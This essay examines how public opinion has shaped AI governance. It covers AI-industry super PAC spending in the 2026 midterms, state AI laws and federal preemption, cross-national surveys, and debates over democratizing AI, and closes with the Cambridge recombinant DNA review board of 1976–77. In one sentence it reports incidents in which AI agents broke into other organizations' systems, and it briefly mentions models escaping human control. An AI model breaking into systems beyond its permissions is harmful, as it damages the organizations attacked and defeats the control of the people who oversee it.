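### Campaign money and the defeat of Alex Bores

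Politicians have a stronger reason than government agencies to care about public opinion because they need votes. They also need money, or at least need to avoid having a lot of it spent against them. In the United States, much of that money passes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Brookings reports that it began with $140 million, including a reported $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The total probably includes pledges, because *Beneficiaries*, a tracker from Citation Needed, had recorded only $75.1 million in contributions from AI industry sources by July 2026.

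Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also gets much of its money from an AI company. Anthropic gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, and Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The Guardrails Alliance, which employees of AI companies organized, collects small donations and has far less money. The campaign over AI regulation was therefore largely a contest between two groups of AI insiders, one of which was closer to majority opinion.

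The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI before running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the support for him from three AI-focused groups at nearly $19 million.

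Bores came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by about two to one. The result is therefore poor evidence that voters rejected regulation or that industry money defeated a supporter of it. It could still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, since few of them could expect $15 million in support.

The networks became more cautious after the primaries. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries, about 42% of it on the Bores race, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers he interviewed thought the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. If they were right, public opinion limited what the networks could do with their money.

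However, spending on safe seats can also be a deliberate strategy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, gives modest sums to candidates who are likely to win anyway, which rewards loyalty and improves its record. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A super PAC's success rate is therefore a poor measure of its influence over voters.

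AI money mostly failed in the close races it entered. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Donors may get more from access to people already in office than from spending on elections. By July, AI industry sources had given over $207 million to 851 federal recipients. Of that, $42 million was listed under President Trump, who wasn't on the ballot, which is more than half of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on all House and Senate races. But Trump had favored a lighter approach to AI before this election cycle began, so the donations can't by themselves explain his policy.

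### What the November elections showed

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Democrats whose platforms included tough positions on data centers also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

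Surveys differ greatly on how much AI influenced votes in the 2026 elections. Over half of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But in an October NBC News poll, only 3% named data centers as the country's most important issue. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1% (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

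These results are compatible, since a voter can call several things major factors but name only one as the most important. None of them measures how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, so they cannot establish that AI was a cause.

CBS also found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats. This is weak evidence that the issue changed votes, because about three quarters of voters were opposed, and most of a group that large will usually back any party that wins clearly. Most Republicans were also opposed, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

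Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue. The article's title overstates how much data centers mattered, since Ruddock lists other reasons for the Democratic victories, such as the price of groceries and gas, corruption, and anger over immigration enforcement.

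Public opinion can affect policy without changing who wins elections when candidates of both parties adopt the popular position. Greg Abbott in Texas and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, and Abbott lost while Shapiro won. At a post-election discussion that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said he took these shifts as signs of public resistance, although he hadn't seen either governor's private polls.

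The winners have also made promises about data centers. Georgia's next governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Maine's, Hannah Pingree, called for statewide pauses on them, and James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end his state's sales tax exemption for them. These promises don't cover how companies train or release models, which governors have little control over. There is also some demand for action against the companies. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Although few of them voted because of AI, many wanted the winners to do something about it.

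### State laws and the attempts to override them

State legislatures have been more responsive than Congress. In September 2025 California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored. Both laws are weaker than the bills their legislatures first approved. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Neither law requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

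Federal preemption could override even these limited laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order can't repeal them.

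The next major attempt to preempt state AI laws also offered federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

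Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

Public support for regulation probably helped to defeat federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, but preemption also had powerful opponents. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their own authority, and some Republicans objected on behalf of children and musicians. Stopping a bill in Congress is also much easier than passing one. Public opinion therefore had more effect when it favored leaving state laws alone than when it favored a new federal law.

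Popular policy changes often fail in the United States, so the lack of a federal law isn't good evidence that the AI industry paid to block one. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. They concluded that wealthy people and organized interests had far more influence than average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the same proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when they disagreed. On either account, majorities like the 68% who say the government has done too little about AI often don't get the policy they want.

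A president can act faster than Congress. Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, when several polls found majorities in favor of one. At the end of the month, he and six companies agreed on the voluntary White House Accord, which now has deadlines in December for hiring auditors and in January for control standards and board reviews.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favored requiring companies to meet independent safety standards. The accord moves some way toward such standards, but it is voluntary, so a company that misses the December deadline will not have broken the law. The accord's timing is consistent with a response to public pressure or to the incidents earlier in the year in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems.

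### The rules people prefer

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides the best evidence on how policy compares with opinion. It uses a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, drawn from online panels with quotas for age, gender and education.

The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Randomizing these features let the researchers measure how much each one affected people's choices.

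People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals with a safety aim about 56% of the time and proposals with an innovation aim about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those choices don't show which aim people preferred. Where the aims differed, these figures imply that people chose safety about 60% of the time. The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

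The overall figures also hide differences between countries. The table compares people's preferences in three countries with the approach to governing AI there, as Lundgren and Tallberg describe it.

| Country | What people preferred | Current approach |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Safety; rules by government; no clear preference between national and international | Innovation; led by the market; national |
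| Germany | Safety; rules by government; international | European Union: safety; public authority; international cooperation |
| China | No clear preference between safety and innovation; rules by government; national | Rapid innovation; led by the state; national |

American AI policy matches public opinion poorly. The preference for safety was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, and support for regulating AI didn't depend on people's ideology or their trust in government.

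China's policy, by contrast, fits the preferences of Chinese respondents fairly well, even though Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. The study counts China's policy as a mismatch only because it compares it with average opinion across all seven countries. The fit within China may partly reflect people coming to prefer the approach their government promotes.

The experiment is a limited guide to what people would accept. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale, so people who preferred safety rules might well tolerate others. Participants chose between governments and companies, with no option for citizens to take part directly. In the workplace, people had no clear preference between the two.

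The European Union shows that elected politicians can pass binding rules on AI. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and ministers from the national governments approved it that May. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Parliament and the governments added those rules after ChatGPT appeared.

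Public opinion may not have caused the law, because few Europeans vote based on AI, and companies lobbied hard over the rules for general-purpose models. But voters who dislike the law can elect people who will change it, and developers have to obey it in the meantime. The White House Accord does not assure Americans that voters can change its terms or that developers must follow them.

### What the companies say and do

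Leaders of the main AI companies often say they should not decide alone. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behavior of AI systems. They said they didn't yet know how to design a process for this.

Brockman later became one of Leading the Future's largest donors. He could argue that a national law made by Congress is more democratic than fifty sets of state rules. But the network also wants that law to regulate AI lightly, which most Americans don't want, and it spent millions of dollars opposing a legislator who had written a popular kind of law.

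When CBS's *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and people making these decisions, and used this as an argument for regulation. Anthropic's donation to a group that favors stronger rules is consistent with that view, though the company still decides for itself what to build and release.

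In September 2026 Amodei also called for moderating the pace of AI development. Most of the public agrees with him, but he had been warning about the dangers of AI for years before the polls turned, so there's little reason to think he was following them. His call doesn't bind his competitors, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to them.

Some company decisions seem to result from public pressure. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay utilities enough to cover the full cost of powering its data centers, and to stop asking towns for property tax reductions. Three months earlier, it had told investors that community opposition was a risk to its business. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the company after talks with the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. That August, OpenAI removed an older model from ChatGPT,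 then restored it for paying customers within days when users protested.

In each of these cases, the people objecting could withhold something the company needed, such as a building permit, legal approval or a subscription. There's no comparably clear case in which general public opinion changed whether a company trained a model or when it released one. Companies don't publish their internal discussions, so opinion may have had an effect outsiders can't see. Anthropic held back Mythos, which shows that a developer can delay a release, but its stated reason was cybersecurity risk.

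### Whether existing accountability is enough

People in the industry can reply that AI companies are already accountable to the public. Customers can leave, investors can sell, injured people can sue, and elected governments can pass the laws voters demand. On this view, new procedures would give extra influence to activists who have lost the argument in ordinary politics.

Customers have some influence over AI companies, as OpenAI's quick reversal over its older model shows, but mostly over the products they use. Someone who cancels a subscription because AI is developing too fast has no way to tell the company why, and the loss may go unnoticed while use is growing. People who don't use AI have no subscription to cancel. Many heavy users still oppose local data centers, so buying a product doesn't mean approving of the industry.

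Lawsuits can work well after someone has suffered a specific harm, and they helped change how chatbots treat teenagers. They are less useful for harms with no identifiable victim or culprit, such as when an employer never advertises a job. In the discussion that Mills covered, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that existing liability law could address some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk. After a severe enough accident, there might be no company left to pay damages and nobody able to sue.

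The appeal to elected government is the most persuasive part of the reply, because light regulation can be a democratic decision even if it's unpopular. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, voters elected Trump, and he repealed it on his first day. Two years later, voters elected a Democratic Congress, which may well pass stricter laws.

Still, voters choose a candidate's whole program, and very few choose on the basis of AI. A politician can therefore ignore majority opinion on AI with little risk of losing an election, particularly when the people who care most about the subject are donors. Elections have this weakness on any issue that few voters prioritize, and AI companies didn't create it. But it means that Congress may not regulate AI the way most people want, even though it has the power to, and companies may release new models several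 times between elections.

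## How much weight public opinion on AI deserves

If Congress doesn't regulate AI the way most people want, that is a failing only if their opinion deserves to count. Critics who would discount it argue that people know too little about AI, that they care more about other issues, that a town's refusal of a data center harms people elsewhere, and that blocking data centers is a poor way to govern AI models.

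### What people know about AI

Some popular claims about data centers are wrong. In 2026 the activist David Hogg drew wide attention by suggesting that companies prove the value of data centers by building them in the richest places first. In the Washington Examiner's *The data center panic is winning while China cheers* (2026), the journalist Brad Polumbo pointed out that Loudoun County, Virginia, is the richest county in the country and has the most data centers. Polumbo thinks people must be "hopelessly misinformed" to prefer a coal plant nearby, as Americans did in Heatmap's poll. But he makes a similar mistake when he claims that data centers slightly lower electricity prices. That fits the national pattern up to 2024 but not the recent cost increases in the PJM region, which includes Loudoun.

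The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), questioned whether most people have real opinions on policy. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Answers four years apart were about as similar as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. Converse inferred that a minority held firm opinions and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

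*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reanalysis of the same interviews, rejected the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, because a person's answers can vary somewhat around a real opinion. Vague questions also make opinions look less stable than they are.

The steady national figures on AI don't disprove Converse's account, since random answers can add up to the same total every year. But random answers would also be spread evenly across the options. In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 9% of adults were more excited than concerned about AI. If people without an opinion had picked one of the three answers at random, a third of them would have chosen "more excited". They could therefore make up at most 27% of the sample and account for at most 9 of the 52 percentage points for "more concerned". So guessing can't explain most of the concern unless people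 without an opinion tend to choose "more concerned".

Even people with firm opinions may be too poorly informed to decide well. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. He argues that citizens have a right to competent political decisions, just as defendants shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence. He therefore takes seriously forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, such as giving extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

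Brennan's comparison also counts against the companies. A court would dismiss a juror who owned shares in the defendant's business, however much she knew about the case. AI executives know far more about models than voters do, but they also stand to gain a great deal from releasing them. So the jury standard supports giving decisions to independent experts more than leaving them to the companies.

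Experts don't agree about the risks either. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%, but more than a third put it at 10% or higher. Among developers, Dario Amodei has called for moderating the pace of AI, while Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has ridiculed the idea that AI will take over the world. There is therefore no expert consensus that the public's fears are mistaken, though this doesn't make the public right.

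The sociologist Brian Wynne criticizes the assumption that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, which researchers call the deficit model. His best-known example, in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), is about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive cesium from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills, and the government restricted sales of their sheep. Scientists expected the contamination to fade within weeks, but they had relied on studies of clay soils, and the peaty soil of the hills kept passing cesium to the grass. Restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. The scientists also dismissed the farmers' warning that hill sheep would do badly in the pens used for an experiment, and later abandoned the experiment.

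The farmers knew about sheep and hills, the subjects the scientists got wrong. Call center workers and teachers may similarly know how AI changes their work, but few people have experience that would help them judge whether a model could escape human control. Other evidence supports Wynne's criticism of the deficit model. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Nick Allum and colleagues, 2008) combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found only a weak link between knowing more science and viewing it favorably.

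People's views of AI also depend on their values. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found in a large American survey that concern about AI was related to whether people favored precaution or unrestricted innovation, as well as to their trust in science and their experience with chatbots. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favorable view of AI. The study also sorted people into 11 groups by their wider values, leaving out their answers about AI. The share with a favorable view ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups, so views of AI differ with people's broad values, but those values are a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

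Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it are different tasks. An engineer can estimate the chance that a new model will help someone attack a hospital's computers, but can't use engineering to decide how large a chance is worth taking for faster drug research. That decision still depends partly on the estimate, since a person who badly overestimates the danger will probably reject a tradeoff she would otherwise accept. People therefore need roughly accurate facts, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

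The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that large, diverse groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts. She draws partly on a result from the social scientist Scott Page. When people estimate a number, the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the true number is 6 and three people guess 2, 4 and 9. Their squared errors are 16, 4 and 9, which average about 9.7, and the variance of their guesses is about 8.7. The group's average guess is 5, so its squared error is 1, the difference between those two figures.

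By the same formula, a group does little better than its members when they share an error. If all three people had seen the same false figure online and guessed 12, 13 and 14, there would be little variance to subtract, and the group would be nearly as wrong as its members. People's beliefs about data centers and water may well share an error in this way. Landemore's argument therefore gives more support to a diverse group that hears and debates evidence than to a poll of people who have read the same posts.

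Some public ignorance also results from secrecy. In *How to really democratize AI*, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann observes that German states use police software from the American company Palantir under names that conceal its origin, such as HessenData and VeRA. She accepts that democracies often decide badly, but thinks that control by corporate boards is worse and that decisions about AI require other kinds of expertise as well as technical. Her comparison with boards needs more evidence than she gives, because a company can be unaccountable and still cautious, as Anthropic was with Mythos.

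The public's lack of knowledge is a good reason not to settle factual questions by poll, but a weaker reason to exclude people from decisions about goals and acceptable risks. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes ways to combine public and expert judgment. For example, the public could list the considerations it thinks are relevant, and experts could then add any that were missed or veto some. The veto would need limits, or experts could use it to remove any consideration they disliked.

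### Caring more about other issues

AI ranked last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that voters don't want her to spend much time on it. A strict law that slowed the economy could also hurt a voter who mildly prefers slower AI but worries constantly about her income. Polls that count every answer equally don't show this difference in intensity.

But a ranking measures how urgent an issue seems, not what people want done about it. Few voters would name aircraft inspection as a top concern, but that doesn't mean they want airlines to inspect themselves. People can ignore a subject because they assume somebody responsible is dealing with it.

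The public's priorities can also change quickly. In Gallup's polls, fewer than 1% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem just before September 11, 2001, and 46% did a month later. Chris McGuire, who studies technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, although it was missing from Gallup's latest list when he wrote. He reasons that the abilities of leading models double about every four months and will therefore grow 250-fold by the election. This is weak support for a political forecast, because a model 250 times more capable on a technical measure need not affect 250 times as many voters. Still, a government that waits for AI to top the list may have to write its rules during a crisis.

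The fact that many people rarely think about AI is a better argument against asking them for a lot of their time. They probably don't want a referendum on every model, and may prefer a regulator that elected politicians can replace.

### What a town's refusal does to other places

A town council that refuses a data center answers only to its own voters, but its decision may send the project to another town or country. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, thinks this makes the opposition harmful. He believes most opponents dislike AI, large technology companies and new construction, and that they often have understandable reasons even when they get the details wrong. But he wants more data centers in the United States because he considers the chips very valuable and the local problems mostly solvable.

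Mowshowitz shares the safety fears of people who support the opposition in the hope of slowing AI down, but he argues that ending construction in the United States would mostly move it abroad. Companies can avoid towns that refuse them only up to a point, and people have already used the shortage of American sites to justify sending very large numbers of chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He considers building abroad much worse, possibly even for human survival, probably because American officials have less power to inspect or shut down a data center in another country, whose rulers could demand access to the computers or the models on them.

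Whether a refusal backfires in this way depends on how much of the lost capacity companies rebuild abroad and how much more dangerous it is there. If they rebuild 80% of it and each unit is 1.5 times as dangerous, the total danger rises by a fifth. If they rebuild only half, each unit would have to be more than twice as dangerous for the total to rise. Nobody has good estimates of either number. So far, developers have often moved projects from Virginia to Texas and the Midwest, which does little to help or harm safety because the same federal government is in charge there.

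The same argument applies to competition with China. McGuire says all other national security priorities depend on the American lead in AI. But he also wants the government to test models before release, and he thinks leaving AI nearly unregulated is as politically unsustainable as a drastic pause. Zhang cites China's underused data centers and argues that the speed of adoption shouldn't be the only measure of a country's strength.

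If one town's decision affects the whole country, the natural remedy is for the country to decide. Congress can weigh the needs of the electricity grid and national security, which a town council can't, and it can address movement abroad directly, for example through the export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. But a data center's neighbors would have almost no influence on a national majority that wanted it built, and a national decision can't bind China. The objection is therefore strong against letting towns settle national questions. It still has some force against a country that slows down alone, though there it supports international agreements as much as it supports building faster.

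A refusal also affects people who want to use AI. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley estimates that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily and objects to campaigners' claim that nobody is asking for data centers. He imagines an 80% Catholic town voting on whether its Muslim residents may build a mosque. The majority would probably refuse, which he thinks shows why a town shouldn't have complete control over what people build.

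The example is a better argument against banning chatbots than against refusing a data center a site. Freedom of religion is a basic right, and a company has no comparable right to build on a particular field. A data center can also serve chatbot users hundreds of miles away, while a Muslim family needs a mosque within reach. Masley accepts democratic control where AI could concentrate power or make extremely dangerous weapons widely available, so he is closer to supporters of wider decision-making on the most advanced models than on data centers.

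### Blocking buildings to influence models

A zoning vote is an imprecise way to govern AI. A council can't approve a data center for cancer research and forbid its use for training a more dangerous model, and the owner may rent the same computers to different customers every month. Refusing a data center raises the cost of computing for everyone, including hospitals and small firms, and the largest developers can best afford the increase. A refusal also sets no safety rules for those developers.

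Supporters of the opposition can accept all of this and still argue that people are using the only veto they have. Strikes are also a blunt tool, but workers have used them to win agreements on matters that have little to do with daily production.

But a strike usually comes with demands. If opponents of a data center can't tell a developer or a legislature what would satisfy them, they can stop the building but have nothing to bargain with. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does make demands, since its moratorium would end once Congress passed certain laws. Most local campaigns make no such demands about AI, and a council couldn't meet them anyway. Residents are entitled to use their veto, but officials would be wrong to infer support for a particular AI policy from it.

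### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

*Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratizing AI": wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits and wider participation in governing it. The paper gives priority to governance, because a public that governed AI might choose to restrict access. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues criticize technology companies for using the language of democracy without considering collective governance.

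In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University, opposes broad and direct participation in governing AI. He first considers whether AI needs democratic approval at all. Power needs such approval when, for example, it coerces people or affects their lives pervasively. He argues that AI never does this by itself, because it always operates within an institution, such as a police force, that already has that power.

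Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, answer that social networks and search engines are influential only because of their algorithms. This reply is stronger for frontier models, since thousands of institutions may adopt the same model within weeks, and democratic control over any one of those institutions would not cover the decision to release the model.

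Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant, because legislatures and regulators already exist. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark, for example, would not settle whether companies may replace translators with AI. This is true, but most business decisions affect somebody, and requiring a further democratic decision on every choice that a law leaves open would go too far. The reply therefore needs a threshold for how serious the effects must be. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) suggest a rough one in *Democratic AI is Possible*, which describes democratic processes as particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

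His objection about the burden of participation is harder to answer. Participation takes time, money and social connections, which the people most harmed by AI often lack, so an open process can give more influence to those who already have it. Wielinga and Buijsman recommend paying participants and concentrating on governance, which requires less unpaid expertise than design. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* raises the same concern as Himmelreich and proposes indirect democratic oversight instead, but adds that AI might make it easier for people to contest decisions and deliberate together.

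Himmelreich's remaining objections concern results. He thinks popular participation would overlook some moral problems and create others, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. If hiring software discriminates against a minority, for instance, a majority vote may not help. Wielinga and Buijsman agree that majority voting is not enough. They want the people affected to have a voice that decision makers take seriously, and think this matters even when it doesn't improve the result.

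They support this with an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among members of a group. Explaining the algorithm did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. People may have valued being heard, or they may have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already chosen well. Either way, the experiment measured how fair people thought the procedure was, which isn't the same as how fair it was.

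Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which is compatible with much of the case for wider decision-making. In the United States this would require a large change, because no agency has the authority to approve or block the release of a model, so there is not yet an administrative process to improve. His argument refutes the idea that more participation is always better, but it is not a reason to leave the decision to developers. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) takes a similarly moderate position in favor of democratization, accepting that it may have drawbacks.

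### Opinion as a veto, a vote or a reason

How much these objections matter depends on what public opinion is supposed to do. It can be a veto, which lets one group stop a project alone; a vote, which gives each person a share in the decision; or a reason that officials must answer, which leaves them free to decide but requires them to explain publicly how they dealt with what people told them.

The objections apply most strongly to a local veto over AI. A town can use a veto because of a false belief and without considering anyone outside it, and the veto blocks a data center when the complaint may be about an AI model. It still makes sense to let residents refuse a data center because of noise, traffic or land, since they know a good deal about these issues in their own town and bear most of the consequences.

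A national vote on the rules for AI, normally through elected representatives, avoids the problem of the wrong target and much of the problem of displacement. Voters' lack of knowledge still counts against it, but hardly more than it counts against votes on taxes or health care, which few people understand in detail. Brennan would accept that comparison and doubt those votes too. Anyone who accepts ordinary democracy needs a special reason, beyond technical difficulty, to exclude AI from it. The low priority voters give AI is a reason to prefer representatives to frequent referendums.

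None of the objections rules out a duty for officials to answer the public. If people are mistaken about how much water data centers use, officials can publish the correct figures, and if a local demand would harm the rest of the country, they can refuse it and explain why. Giving reasons also constrains officials. As the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995), a reason is more general than the decision it supports, so anyone who gives one is at least partly committed to treating similar cases the same way.

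American law already imposes such a duty. For most binding rules, federal agencies must invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and courts can strike down a rule that an agency has not adequately explained. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the federal highway safety agency for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without a good enough explanation. The agency that ran the 2024 consultation on model weights had no comparable duty, because it was preparing a report rather than a rule.

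A duty to answer can become a formality without a court or legislature to enforce it. A developer could reply to every objection and still release its model as planned. *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, by demnext, describes this weakness in AI companies' own public consultations. The companies choose the questions, often leave out the most important ones, and don't have to follow the results.

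## What happened when earlier technologies met public opposition

Public opinion has influenced decisions about earlier technologies in different ways. Austrian voters stopped a finished nuclear power plant from opening, and Swedes voted on the future of their nuclear plants. The British government asked people what they thought of genetically modified crops and then had to respond to their views. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents heard the evidence on genetic engineering and recommended rules for it. In Washington, opponents stopped a federal data-pooling plan without a public vote. These disputes are decades old, which is long enough to judge how the decisions turned out.

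### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 to 1977

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1974 many molecular biologists voluntarily put off the experiments they thought most dangerous. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, issued safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 to P4 by how strictly they contained organisms.

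Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of Cambridge. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) reports that the university had advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA. Residents feared that new organisms would escape through the sewers or the air vents. They also objected to having no part in the decision, and Cambridge Day recounts that pickets outside city hall carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". The dispute divided scientists too, and some of Harvard's own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe.

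In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended it by three months. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan wrote that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral ones. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and few of them had an open mind. He chose residents instead, including a nurse, a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a physician and a former mayor.

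The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

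The council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law in February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies, which the NIH couldn't regulate. It required laboratories to train their staff, test organisms for antibiotic resistance and monitor workers' health. It banned the most hazardous experiments, set fines of $200 a day and created a permanent committee to inspect laboratories. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had proposed a total ban, but when that failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the rules. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councillor Barbara Ackermann said that if scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

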